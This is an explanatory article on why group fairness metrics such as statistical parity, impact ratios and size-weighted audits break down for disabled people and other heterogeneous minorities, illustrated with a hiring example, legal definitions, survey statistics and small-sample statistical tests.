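# Why group fairness metrics break down for disability and other highly heterogeneous minorities

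## What group fairness metrics compare, and how disability is defined

A group fairness metric compares a model's average results, such as selection rates or error rates, across groups of people. Employers, lenders and public agencies use machine-learned models to shortlist applicants, approve loans and pick cases for review. An auditor who suspects that such a model disadvantages women can compare its average results for women and men. Most research on AI fairness has concerned race and gender, as Binns and Kirkham note in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021). Disability fits the method less easily because the calculation needs a record of who belongs to which group, and laws, surveys and official records define disability differently.

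### Three ways to compare groups

In the usual notation, $\hat{Y}$ is the model's decision, with 1 meaning favourable, $A$ is the group a person belongs to, and $Y$ is the correct answer, such as whether an applicant was worth hiring. The online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* works through the main definitions using invented hiring data with male, female and non-binary applicants, and this section uses its numbers.

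Statistical parity, which the chapter calls demographic parity, requires that groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

The model in the chapter selects 22.6% of men and 10.8% of non-binary applicants, a gap of about 12 percentage points, whereas parity would mean equal selection rates.

The impact ratio expresses the same comparison as a quotient, with one group's selection rate over that of a reference group $r$:

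$$\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=r)}$$

With men as the reference group, the ratio for non-binary applicants is 10.8 / 22.6, or 0.48. US practice often treats a value below 0.8 as a warning.

Equalised odds concerns mistakes. It requires equal error rates among people whose correct answer is the same:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

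Among applicants recorded as hired in the data, the model rejects 36% of the non-binary applicants and 19% of the men, so it misses equalised odds by 17 points. The metric's reliability depends on $Y$, which in this data set is the past hiring decision. If earlier recruiters were biased, the metric measures the model's errors against their biased decisions.

Statistical parity avoids that problem because it ignores $Y$. But if a larger share of one group is suitable for the job, even a model that never errs will violate parity. When those shares differ, a useful model also cannot in general satisfy both parity and equalised odds.

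Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, put most of these definitions into one general form:

$$|m(G) - m(\cdot)| < \epsilon \quad \text{for every group } G$$

Here $m(G)$ is the model's performance on group $G$, $m(\cdot)$ is its performance on everybody, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. Performance can mean accuracy, a false positive rate or some other average. A model passes if its performance on every group is within $\epsilon$ of the overall figure. The formula doesn't specify which groups to compare, and for disability that choice matters a great deal. An auditor could use a single group, "disabled", or a separate group for every impairment.

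### A shortlist of 20 from 1,000 applicants

In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018), Trewin, then an accessibility researcher at IBM, imagines a job with 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled. Everyone takes an online test of their knowledge of the field. An AI system combines the test results with résumés and application letters and proposes 20 people for interview.

Five of the 50 disabled applicants use assistive technology, such as a magnifier or a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud). The test is not fully accessible, so these five take longer to complete it. If the system scores slow answers as weak, it may reject all five, even though it has no record that they are disabled.

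Statistical parity requires one disabled applicant on this shortlist. Twenty interviews for 1,000 applicants is a rate of 2%, and 2% of the 50 disabled applicants is one person. The other 19 interviewees are 2% of the remaining 950 applicants, so the impact ratio is 1. Trewin adds that meeting this target does not guarantee that the most qualified candidates are selected.

With a shortlist of 20, the impact ratio is 0 if no disabled applicant is interviewed, 1 if one is, and about 2.1 if two are. It therefore falls below the 0.8 threshold only when every disabled applicant is excluded. The difference form can miss even that case. If an auditor applies the general formula to selection rates and sets $\epsilon$ at five percentage points, a shortlist with no disabled people passes, because the disabled group's rate of 0% is only two points below the overall 2%.

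### What counts as a disability

Both calculations took the number 50 as given, but that number depends on how disability is defined. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) describes two standard models in an article on estimating disability from administrative records. In the medical model, people are disabled because of their impairments or conditions. In the social model, society creates disability through barriers that stop people with certain conditions from taking part as others do. The five slow test-takers would be disabled because of their eyesight under the medical model and because of the test under the social model.

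A group fairness metric treats $A$ as a fixed fact about a person that the auditor knows before examining the system. The medical model of disability fits this assumption fairly well, at least for stable conditions. Under the social model, whether someone is disabled depends partly on their surroundings, which include the system being audited. Trewin takes the social view and defines disability as a mismatch between a person's needs and the available infrastructure. Under this definition, making a test accessible removes the mismatch for that test.

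The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is close to the social model. Its text, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2006), describes disability as "an evolving concept" that results from the interaction between people with impairments and "attitudinal and environmental barriers". Under Article 1, persons with disabilities "include" those with long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments which, together with various barriers, may hinder their participation in society. The word "include" leaves the class open. ESCWA, the UN's regional commission for Western Asia, observes that the Convention does not explicitly define disability, so an auditor cannot use it as a rule for assigning values to $A$.

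US law is more definite, though also very broad. In the *Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990* (ADA), as later amended, the U.S. Congress provided three routes into the category:

- an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, such as seeing, walking or concentrating;
- a record of such an impairment;
- being someone whom others regard as having such an impairment.

The third route covers people with no limitation at all. The ADA National Network's *How Is Disability Defined in the Americans with Disabilities Act?* gives the example of a person with scars from a severe burn. Conditions that come and go count if they would be limiting when active. The law also disregards the benefit of medication, hearing aids and most other aids, but not ordinary glasses, so a person who hears well with a hearing aid can still be legally disabled.

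One employment provision of the ADA bears directly on Trewin's test. It forbids employers to use a test that tends to exclude a class of disabled people, or a single "individual with a disability", unless the employer shows that the test relates to the job and serves a business necessity. Excluding one person can be enough to violate the provision, and it doesn't require anyone to compute a rate.

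In Britain, section 6 of the *Equality Act 2010* covers anyone whose physical or mental impairment has a "substantial and long-term adverse effect" on their ability to carry out normal day-to-day activities. Long-term generally means at least twelve months. Recurring conditions can also qualify, and the *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a young woman whose colitis, a bowel disease, flares up and subsides. Binns and Kirkham list conditions that courts, tribunals and regulations have accepted as disabilities, including back problems, a peanut allergy, severe eczema, dyslexia, depression and schizophrenia.

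Writers disagree about which model the British statute follows. ONS aligns it with the social model, whereas Binns and Kirkham consider the UN Convention wider than the statute and less medical in emphasis. The wording of section 6 supports Binns and Kirkham, because it defines disability by starting with an impairment and then considering its effects on the person. The social model is easier to see in the separate duty to make reasonable adjustments, which are changes that remove a disadvantage a disabled person faces.

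Another rule in Section 6 makes it difficult to treat disabled people as a single group. It is fairly clear who shares a race or sex, but people share the characteristic of disability only if they "have the same disability". This affects claims of indirect discrimination, in which a rule applies to everyone but puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. A blind applicant who brought such a claim against Trewin's employer would compare blind applicants with others, rather than use the selection rate of all 50 disabled applicants, of whom two or three might be blind.

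### How the count moves with the question

Statisticians have to draw a line between who counts as disabled and who doesn't, and their choices show how much that line can move. *Census Bureau Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACS Disability Questions* (Young, 2023) describes a field test for the American Community Survey, the largest US household survey. In 2022 the Census Bureau gave some households the existing six yes-or-no questions, several of which ask about "serious difficulty" with activities such as hearing or walking. Other households received graded questions, adapted from an international set, with four answers ranging from "no difficulty" to "cannot do at all". The Bureau then tried two cut-offs on the graded answers to decide who counted as disabled.

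| Questions and cut-off | Share disabled | Disabled people per 1,000 | Interviews out of 20 under statistical parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, "a lot of difficulty" or worse | 8.1% | 81 | 1.6 |
| Existing yes-or-no questions | 13.9% | 139 | 2.8 |
| Graded, "some difficulty" or worse | 31.7% | 317 | 6.3 |

The last column applies Trewin's 20 interviews to 1,000 people who mirror the US population, though no real applicant pool does. The same shortlist, with three disabled people on it, would pass comfortably under one cut-off and fall well short under another.

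The make-up of the group changes along with its size. Under the existing questions, difficulty seeing is one of the rarer types, at 2.6% of the population, while difficulty walking or climbing stairs is the most common, at 7.4%. With the wide cut-off, difficulty seeing rises to 16.3% and narrowly becomes the most common type. In interviews before the field test, some people reported trouble seeing because their glasses prescription was out of date. A model that works badly for blind users could look acceptable if most of the people in its "visually disabled" group just needed new glasses.

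The wording of a question can also exclude people whom the law might cover. The graded hearing question asks about difficulty "even if using a hearing aid", so someone whose hearing aid works well would answer "no difficulty" but might still have a disability under the ADA.

Young's presentation recommended the graded questions with the strict cut-off. The U.S. Census Bureau (2024) recorded objections that this would lower the estimated number of disabled people, and concern that changing the questions could affect programme funding. The Bureau then kept the existing questions for the 2025 survey, according to Access Press' *Changes in collecting disability info* (2024).

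British figures are higher. The *Family Resources Survey* (2026), from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, puts the disabled share of the population at 25%, or 16.7 million people, in the year to March 2025, up from 20% ten years earlier. Among working-age adults the share is 23%, so Trewin's 50 in 1,000 looks low unless it is read as the number who would tell an employer. The Labour Force Survey, another official source, put the working-age share at 24.8% in spring 2024, according to the Economics Observatory.

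Two data sources can also give similar totals for disability while counting different people. ONS linked education, health and benefit records for England and Wales and used them to infer who was likely to be disabled. This method classed 18.0% of the population as disabled, close to the 17.5% who described themselves as disabled in the 2021 census. But among people with a usable status in both sources, 5.4 million counted as disabled in both, 4.1 million only in the records and 3.3 million only in the census. About 42% of the people counted as disabled in at least one source were therefore counted in both. Two auditors using these different sources could report almost the same group size while studying largely different groups.

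The standard British question asks whether a condition limits a person's daily activities. Participants at the Royal Statistical Society & Centre for Public Data's *Improving Disability Data Workshop* (2026) pointed out that fewer people would report a limitation if society became more inclusive. Those no longer counted as disabled would tend to be the people whose barriers had gone, so a comparison of disabled and non-disabled people over time could show a widening gap even while conditions improved.

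Even when a definition of disability is agreed, the people it covers have little in common. Of disabled working-age adults in the DWP survey, 46% report a mental health impairment, 40% a mobility impairment and 33% one of stamina, breathing or fatigue, and many report more than one. This heterogeneity is the first of four features that strain group fairness metrics. The second is that dividing disabled people into more uniform subgroups leaves few people in each. Third, many people do not disclose their disability, often for good reason, so auditors cannot tell which group they belong to. Fourth, some disabled people are outliers, whose data are far from most of the data a model learned from, as with the slow response times in Trewin's test. Researchers and lawyers have drawn four different conclusions. Some argue that a single disability category hides discrimination and that audits must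 examine differences within it. Others would keep the group comparison but use statistics suited to small numbers. Advocates of individual fairness would instead require a system to treat people alike when they are alike for the task at hand. A fourth group focuses on barriers and would have organisations remove them for each person who meets them.

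## The case that a single disability category hides discrimination

The argument for looking inside the disability category starts from cases like Trewin's shortlist, in which an inaccessible test slows down the five applicants who use assistive technology but doesn't affect the other 45 disabled applicants. An auditor who compares all 50 with everyone else is mostly measuring people the test didn't affect. Proponents think the example is typical, because disabled people differ in ways that determine which systems fail them.

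### How disabled people differ from one another

Trewin argues that a data field with a few fixed options cannot capture disability. People are disabled in many ways and to different degrees, their disabilities often change over time, and one person can have several at once. British figures for people aged 16 to 64 support this. In the Department for Work and Pensions' *The employment of disabled people 2025* (2025), 8.3% of those whose main health condition is diabetes say it limits their daily activities a lot, compared with 52.8% of those with a progressive illness that the survey doesn't list elsewhere. More than half of disabled people (56.2%) report more than one long-term condition. Nearly one in three people who count as disabled in one year no longer do the next, so an auditor using last year's records would misclassify many people.

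Sorting people by diagnosis doesn't produce uniform groups either. Trewin quotes a saying from the autism community: "When you've met one person with autism, you've met one person with autism." The survey's label "mental health condition" covers people with depression or anxiety, 26.2% of whom say the condition limits them a lot, and people with other mental illnesses, 51.5% of whom say the same. Physical impairments vary too. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) describes a workshop of 40 people, including disability advocates and AI researchers, where one participant mentioned a friend who pushes their wheelchair backwards with their feet. A self-driving car could misjudge where that person was heading even if its training data included wheelchair users.

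These differences matter partly because different AI systems are likely to fail different groups of disabled people. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) reviews the main kinds of AI system and identifies whom each is likely to fail. Face recognition may fail people with Down syndrome, or blind people who wear dark glasses and don't turn towards the camera. Speech recognition has trouble with deaf speakers' accents and with dysarthria, a condition that affects how clearly a person speaks. Gesture recognition is likely to fail people with a tremor, and its accuracy may vary over a single day with the timing of their medication. Software that infers emotion from writing may misread autistic people. Many of these are hypotheses, as the paper makes plain, though it cites existing evidence for speech recognition. A person whom one system shuts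 out may use another without trouble.

People with different disabilities can need opposite things. Synthetic speech at its default speed may be too fast for some people with intellectual disabilities and too slow for some blind people. A developer who averaged disabled testers' preferred speeds could conclude that the default needed no change.

Trewin and colleagues conclude that fairness tests that group all disabled people together will miss bias against particular groups among them. They give the example of an inaccessible online test, which does not disadvantage wheelchair users but may stop people who navigate by keyboard alone from finishing.

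In *Fairness of AI for People with Disabilities*, White considers a proposal to judge an algorithm by comparing how people's lives would go under different designs. An evaluator would have to foresee harms and benefits for people in very different circumstances, and White warns that they may be tempted to simplify the task by generalising from group membership. Drawing on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, White adds that disability affects how far a person can turn income and other goods into well-being. Group fairness metrics ignore this difference because they count every favourable decision equally. An interview in a building with no lift is worth little to a wheelchair user, but it counts as much towards statistical parity as any other interview.

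### The same example with 100,000 applicants

Hardly any statistic would reveal much about the five people and 20 interviews in Trewin's shortlist, but a larger shortlist could also hide discrimination. If every number were a hundred times larger, the system could meet statistical parity exactly and still reject everyone who uses assistive technology.

| Applicants | Number | Interviews | Selection rate |
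|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled | 95,000 | 1,900 | 2.0% |
| Disabled, all | 5,000 | 100 | 2.0% |
| Disabled, using assistive technology | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| Disabled, others | 4,500 | 100 | 2.2% |

The disabled and non-disabled rates are equal and the impact ratio is 1, but none of the 500 assistive-technology users gets an interview. At the general rate of 2%, they would have had about ten. Chance alone would leave them with none in only about one of every 24,000 such rounds. The data therefore contain ample evidence of exclusion that doesn't show up in the group comparison.

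This happens because the selection rate for disabled applicants, $r_D$, is a weighted average of the rates for the subgroups:

$$r_D = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of disabled applicants who belong to subgroup $k$, and $r_k$ is that subgroup's selection rate. In the example, 0.1 × 0% + 0.9 × 2.22% = 2%. Statistical parity constrains only this overall rate, so a high rate in one subgroup can offset a low rate in another. Adding more applicants doesn't change the overall rate as long as the subgroup shares and rates stay the same.

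The example requires the other 4,500 disabled applicants to do slightly better than non-disabled ones, which could happen if a developer adjusted a model until the interview rate for disabled applicants reached 2%. The extra interviews would go to disabled applicants whose scores were already close to the threshold, and the people with slow test times would stay far below it.

But a system can exclude a subgroup without triggering the usual warning, even without any such adjustment. Suppose it rejects everyone in a subgroup that makes up a share $w$ of disabled applicants, and treats the rest exactly like non-disabled applicants. The impact ratio is then $1 - w$. For the assistive-technology users $w$ is 0.1, so the ratio is 0.9, which is above the 0.8 threshold. The ratio would fall below 0.8 only if the system excluded more than a fifth of all disabled applicants.

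Guo and colleagues make the same point about accuracy and other overall performance measures, which can hide a sharp drop for a small group. They add that training a model to maximise such a measure will probably neglect disabled people.

### Employment by type of disability

Labour market outcomes also vary widely within the category. In the UK, 53% of disabled people of working age had a job in April to June 2026, against 82.4% of non-disabled people, according to Disability News Service's *New DWP figures fail again to provide clarity on employment disadvantage* (2026). The table below uses figures for 2024–25, when the gap over the whole year was 26.8 percentage points. The last column is the non-disabled rate for that year, about 82%, minus each rate in the table.

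| Disabled people aged 16 to 64, 2024–25 | In work | Points behind non-disabled people |
|---|---|---|
| Main condition: stomach, liver, kidney or digestive | 68.8% | 13 |
| One health condition only | 65.4% | 17 |
| Main condition: musculoskeletal | 61.1% | 21 |
| All disabled people | 55.3% | 27 |
| Main condition: mental health | 48.4% | 34 |
| Main condition: autism | 31.4% | 51 |
| Five or more health conditions | 30.5% | 52 |

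The employment gap between people with digestive conditions and autistic people is 37 points, wider than the 27-point gap between disabled and non-disabled people. People with epilepsy are also near the bottom. Epilepsy Action's *New disability employment data show “little progress” for people with epilepsy* reports that only around 33% of them are in work and that they face the second-largest pay gap of any disability. Hatton (2025) reports an employment rate of 4.6% among adults aged 18 to 64 with learning disabilities, the British term for intellectual disabilities. That figure comes from a separate set of statistics, so it doesn't belong in the table, but it suggests that some disabled people fare far worse than any group listed there.

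Comparing the 37-point range across conditions with the 27-point disability gap somewhat overstates the case. The gap is a difference between two averages, while the range is a difference between the highest and lowest rates, which tends to grow as more conditions are listed, especially when some samples are small. It is fairer to compare two large groups. Musculoskeletal and mental health conditions are each the main condition of about 2.5 million disabled people, and their employment rates differ by 13 points. A single disability category therefore still hides a large difference, about half the size of the disability gap.

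These rates do not measure discrimination either. Nearly half of disabled people who report autism are aged 16 to 24, compared with 13% of all disabled people, and they are more likely to have no qualifications. Disabled graduates are 11.5 points less likely to be in work than non-disabled graduates, but among people with no qualifications the difference is 38.1 points. Employment also tends to be lower for conditions that more people describe as very limiting (the correlation is −0.7). So some of the 37-point difference might remain even if no employer discriminated. But the figures do show that the average for disabled people depends heavily on who is in the category.

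The make-up of the category has also changed. The Department for Work and Pensions found that the number of disabled people whose main condition was a mental health one doubled between 2013–14 and 2024–25, while the number whose main condition was musculoskeletal grew by 5%.

A rise in the number of people who report a disability can mislead anyone who tracks a single average over time. For years, official figures appeared to show the disability employment gap narrowing. Disability News Service reports that researchers at Cardiff Business School traced this to a sharp rise in the share of people reporting a condition that limits their activities. After allowing for that rise, they found that the gap had widened slightly between 2013 and 2020. An employer that tracks a single selection rate for disabled applicants could make the same mistake. If applicants with milder conditions began to declare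 them, the rate might rise even though the hiring model treated nobody any better.

### Whether disability differs from sex and race

One objection is that every protected group is varied, yet nobody concludes that auditors should stop comparing women with men. Binns and Kirkham agree that fairness methods are wrong to assume, as they typically do, that people fall into neat categories. They consider this assumption wrong for all protected characteristics, but "especially so" for disability. Trewin and colleagues likewise say that race and gender are more complex than two-group metrics allow, and they expect that methods suited to disability would also improve audits for race and gender.

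The employment figures support the objection that a category is not discredited just because the variation within it is wider than the gap between groups. If it were, auditors would also have to give up on sex. Among non-disabled people, 85.2% of men and 78.6% of women are in work, a gap of 6.6 points. The gap between non-disabled and disabled women is 23.1 points, more than three times as large. Among disabled people, there is no clear gap between the sexes, with 54.9% of men and 55.5% of women in work.

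The case for treating disability differently must therefore rest on how the harm arises. A model that marks down women can often do so through signals that many women share. Trewin and colleagues mention a recruiting system at Amazon that learned to devalue women's résumés, and comparing average results for women and men is a good way to find such a fault. Disabled applicants have no comparable set of shared signals. Using a screen reader may slow an applicant's test answers, facial paralysis may produce an unusual expression in a video interview, and a long illness may leave a gap in an employment history. A system that penalises one of these signals may have no effect on most disabled applicants.

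When employers know about a disability, prejudice against disabled people in general may cause much of the harm, and a metric with a single disability category can detect it. Trewin cites a field study in which cover letters disclosing a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome drew 26% fewer positive responses, although neither condition was likely to affect productivity in the job. The argument that disability is too varied for a single category is stronger for automated systems that have no record of the disability but respond to its effects on a person's data.

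### Other minorities with the same difficulty

Some other minorities are more like disabled people in this respect than women are. White compares people with speech disabilities to linguistic minorities, because a speech recogniser performs poorly for both when its training data leave them out. A label such as "non-native speakers" covers people with many different first languages, and a recogniser that works for one accent may fail on another.

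Broad ethnic labels can also hide disparities among disabled people. In Britain, 66.8% of disabled people of Indian ethnicity are in work, compared with 43.0% of those of Pakistani ethnicity and about 55.6% of White disabled people. If an auditor merged the Indian and Pakistani groups under the label "Asian", and the two were equal in size, their combined rate would be 54.9%. That is less than a percentage point below the White rate, so the auditor might report no disparity, even though one group is about 11 points ahead of White disabled people and the other about 13 points behind. Like the figures by condition, these don't show what caused the differences.

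People in the "other" category may have even less in common, because the label means only that none of the listed options fitted. In the Department for Work and Pensions release, the number of disabled people with an "other" main condition grew by 980,000 in eleven years, to about 1.7 million. The department suggests that long COVID and conditions linked to the menopause may account for some of them. People who report an "other" condition are also more than twice as likely as the remaining disabled people to have five or more conditions. If an audit found that a hiring model rejected too many people in this group, the employer would have little idea what to fix.

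### What splitting the category achieves

In the larger version of Trewin's example, reporting assistive-technology users separately changes the impact ratio from 1 to 0. It also helps the employer find a remedy, because the obvious thing these 500 people share is the trouble they had with the test. The employer can make the test accessible or stop scoring response times. An employer who looked only at the overall rate for disabled people would see nothing to correct. Even if that rate were low, the employer might only add a few disabled people to the shortlist and leave the test unchanged.

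The benefit depends on choosing subgroups that match the barrier. Diagnosis is a common choice because surveys record it, but it often matches the barrier poorly. Many people who report difficulty seeing don't use a screen reader, and some people with perfect sight navigate by keyboard because they have a tremor. For the online test, the relevant subgroup is everyone who takes it with assistive technology or navigates it by keyboard. For a video interview system that scores facial movements, Trewin and colleagues name autistic people, blind people who don't make eye contact, people with facial paralysis and people who have survived a stroke. No single list of subgroups suits both systems. Trewin and colleagues advise developers to identify at the outset the people whose data might be unusual for a particular system, and to involve them in the design.

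Subgroups also multiply quickly. The six yes-or-no questions in the American Community Survey allow 63 combinations of difficulties, which is more than the number of disabled applicants in Trewin's original pool. Six questions with four graded answers each would allow 4,095. If the 5,000 disabled applicants in the larger example were spread evenly over the 63 combinations, each combination would have about 79 applicants and, at a rate of 2%, one or two interviews. In practice, most applicants would fall into a few common combinations, leaving hardly anyone in many of the others.

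Trewin considers it impractical to test every possible subgroup, and expects auditors will rarely have enough people or enough detail about their disabilities. The Department for Work and Pensions likewise leaves Bangladeshi and Chinese people out of its analysis of disability employment by ethnicity because the samples are small. At the general interview rate, the five assistive-technology users in Trewin's original pool would get an average of 0.1 interviews between them, so an auditor who found none of them on the shortlist would learn almost nothing about whether the system was fair.

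## The case for keeping group comparisons and accounting for small numbers

In Trewin's example, 980 of the 1,000 applicants get no interview, so a disabled applicant's rejection doesn't by itself show whether disability played any part. Detecting a pattern requires comparing the results of many disabled applicants with other people's. Some researchers therefore want to keep group comparisons and repair the statistics behind them. The usual metrics treat rates measured on ten people and ten thousand people as equally reliable. The proposed repairs account for group size, and some also use data about other groups to improve the estimate for a small one.

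### What chance does to a shortlist of 20

A single disabled interviewee moves the impact ratio for Trewin's shortlist from 0 to 1, so chance can decide the result. If the employer drew the 20 names at random, the shortlist would include none of the 50 disabled applicants about 35% of the time. The impact ratio would then be 0, so an auditor who relied on the 0.8 threshold would flag more than a third of fair lotteries. The threshold also misses real unfairness. If a system gave each disabled applicant half the chance of a non-disabled one, at least one disabled person would still reach the shortlist about 40% of the time, and the ratio would be 1 or higher.

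Statisticians call this sampling error: a measured rate differs from the underlying one because of who happens to be in the data. The standard error gives its typical size for a group of $n$ people with an underlying rate $p$:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 disabled applicants and a 2% selection rate, the standard error is 2 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. With the 5,000 disabled applicants in the larger version of the example, it falls to 0.2 points.

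Audits of real data have the same problem. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing clinical risk models, reports simulations in which a standard test looked for a true gap of five percentage points in error rates. The test detected the gap in 9% of runs with 500 patients per group and in 73% with 8,000. None of the 78 subgroups in the benchmark had 8,000 patients. The median subgroup had 308, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. The paper also lists minimum detectable gaps that are smaller than these detection rates imply, so the exact numbers needed are uncertain, but 308 patients are too few by either set of figures. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which also concerns clinical models, only 57 of 156 subgroups had enough patients for an adequate test.

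Each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. Himmelreich and colleagues estimate that an audit in Europe might have to cover 2,592 combinations of three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. That is more than two combinations for every applicant in Trewin's pool, and it leaves out age and disability. Adding a single yes-or-no disability question would double the count to 5,184. Adding the six questions in the American Community Survey instead, which allow 64 patterns of answers including "no" to all of them, would raise it to 165,888.

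Many auditors leave small groups out. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits give the same verdict when repeated, compares selection rates only for groups with at least 100 test records. A rule like that would remove all 50 disabled applicants from Trewin's audit. The study also gives a reason for caution about borderline verdicts. It ran the same models under different numerical settings and checked whether each gap stayed on the same side of a five-point limit. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where sampling error alone left it open, and in none of the other 43.

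### Weighting a gap by the size of the group

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) keeps small groups in the audit but gives them less weight. Its auditor is a program that searches for a rule, based on the protected attributes, that predicts the model's decisions better than chance. If "deaf and over 60" predicts rejection, for example, deaf people over 60 are being rejected more often than others. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a known problem in machine learning. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), that problem is intractable in the worst case, but ordinary learning software handles it in practice. The approach suits disability because nobody has to guess in advance which of thousands of combinations matter, though the program can search only the attributes recorded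 in the data.

A search over so many groups would nearly always find a tiny one whose members had simply been unlucky. Kearns and colleagues therefore multiply each gap by $\alpha(G)$, the group's share of the population:

$$\alpha(G)\,|m(G) - m(\cdot)| < \epsilon \quad \text{for every group } G$$

If no disabled applicant reaches Trewin's shortlist, the gap from the overall rate is 2 percentage points and the disabled share is 5%, so the weighted gap is 0.001. Multiplying that by the 1,000 applicants gives one missing interview. The weighted gap is therefore meaningful as a rough count of the people affected, but it is a poor measure of how badly a member of the group fares.

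Himmelreich and colleagues object to the weighting based on three tests they think any fairness metric for small groups should pass. "Minimal justice" requires that the standard be no lower for some groups than for others, especially for groups that have faced discrimination. "Consistent conceptualization" requires a metric to apply one idea of fairness throughout, so a metric built on equality fails if it lets a small number of people suffer severe discrimination. "Incentive compatibility" requires that nobody can improve a score by collecting less data or making predictions they know to be wrong. Statistical parity fails this test because a model whose predictions are all correct may have to introduce errors to equalise the rates.

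Size weighting fails the test of minimal justice. A group one-tenth the size of another can have a gap ten times as wide without breaking the rule, and a group whose share is below $\epsilon$ has no protection. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, that includes the five assistive-technology users, who are 0.5% of the applicants. A system could be wrong about all five and right about everybody else, and their weighted gap would still be only 0.005.

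Himmelreich and colleagues also argue that weighting discourages data collection. In their example, a model is 15% accurate for a group and 85% accurate overall, a gap of 0.7. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007. If the developer collects more data about the group until it makes up 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 (misprinted in the paper as .014). The score is then twenty times worse, although the model is no less fair. When they varied the amount of data from a small group in real data sets, the weighted gap rose consistently in two of the four they examined in detail and less regularly in the other two. An auditor could avoid the problem by taking $\alpha(G)$ from a population survey instead of the audit data, but the objection from minimal justice would remain, because the true share of screen-reader users is small too.

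### Testing whether chance could explain a gap

Another fix is to leave the measured gap unadjusted and test whether chance could have produced it. Auditors usually do this with a confidence interval, a range of values for the true gap that are compatible with the data. If the interval excludes zero, they conclude that there is a disparity.

The standard formula for such an interval fails when nobody in the group gets an interview. It estimates the group's uncertainty from $p(1-p)/n$, which is 0 when the selection rate $p$ is 0. Suppose all five assistive-technology users miss Trewin's shortlist. The standard interval then puts their selection rate between 1.1 and 2.9 percentage points below everyone else's, so the auditor would report discrimination. But a random draw would leave out all five 90% of the time, and the auditor would wrongly report discrimination each time.

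Bayesian methods avoid this false certainty. The auditor starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each rate is before anyone looks at the data, and updates it with the observed counts. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) proposed this approach in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* for audits that combine several attributes, and named disability as one dimension of disadvantage. They found the approach useful on census data and on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants and reoffending.

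Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, combined the two kinds of interval in a procedure for statistical parity:

1. Count the people in four cells: selected and rejected members of the group, and selected and rejected people outside it.
2. If every cell holds at least 30 people, compute the standard interval. Otherwise, start from a flat prior, add the counts, draw many plausible sets of rates from the result and take the middle 95% of the gaps they imply.
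3. Report the gap together with its interval.
4. Declare a violation if the interval excludes zero.

At a 2% selection rate, a group needs about 1,500 members for 30 to get interviews, so nearly every disability subgroup would fall under the Bayesian branch. The table below shows that branch's results for groups in which nobody gets an interview.

| Group with no interviews | Members | 95% interval for its selection rate | Rate for everyone else |
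|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive-technology users, original pool | 5 | 0.4% to 46% | 2.0% |
| All disabled applicants, original pool | 50 | 0.05% to 7.0% | 2.1% |
| Assistive-technology users, larger pool | 500 | almost 0% to 0.7% | 2.0% |

Only the last interval excludes the rate for everyone else, so only there can the auditor report a violation.

Ferrara and colleagues compared their procedure with a fixed threshold of ten percentage points on COMPAS and on Adult, a census data set about income. They repeated the audit on 20 random training and test splits of each data set. In some small groups, every measured gap exceeded the threshold, although the intervals were far too wide to support a conclusion. In one large group, the threshold missed a gap that was under ten points but statistically clear. Weighting the gaps by group size did not solve the problem, because no single cut-off on the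 weighted gap separated the statistically clear violations from the rest. The protected attributes in both data sets were race, age and sex, so the comparison doesn't show how the procedure would perform on disability.

The choice of prior matters most where data are scarcest. A flat prior treats every selection rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which poorly describes a shortlist that only 2% of applicants reach. When all five assistive-technology users are rejected, it gives an average estimate of 14% for their selection rate, seven times the general rate. An auditor could instead base the prior on earlier results, but these can push the estimate the other way. Ferrara and colleagues tried this on a group of two people in the Adult data. With the flat prior, the interval for the gap ran from −19 to +49 points. With the strongest of four priors based on the training data, one end of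 the interval was at 0.000, on the edge of a finding of discrimination. For a group of 1,522 people, the choice of prior moved the ends of the interval by less than two points.

### How small is too small

Some groups are so small that no result could show they were at a disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculated this resolution limit for a range of overall rejection rates. When a model rejects 30% of people overall, a group of ten must have at least six rejections for the test to detect a disadvantage. At an overall rate of 50%, the same group must have at least nine. At 90%, the smallest group in which the test can detect a disadvantage has 35 members, all of whom must be rejected.

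Trewin's employer rejects 98% of applicants. If each member of a group has a 98% chance of rejection, the chance that all $n$ of them miss out is $0.98^n$. A two-sided test at the usual 5% level allows 2.5% for results this extreme in one direction, so the group must satisfy

$$0.98^n \le 0.025$$

which gives about 183 people. Trewin's 50 disabled applicants fall well short, so even a shortlist with no disabled people on it cannot demonstrate discrimination by numbers alone. If 5% of applicants are disabled, the employer would need about 3,700 applicants to reach 183 disabled ones. For assistive-technology users, at five per thousand, it would need about 37,000.

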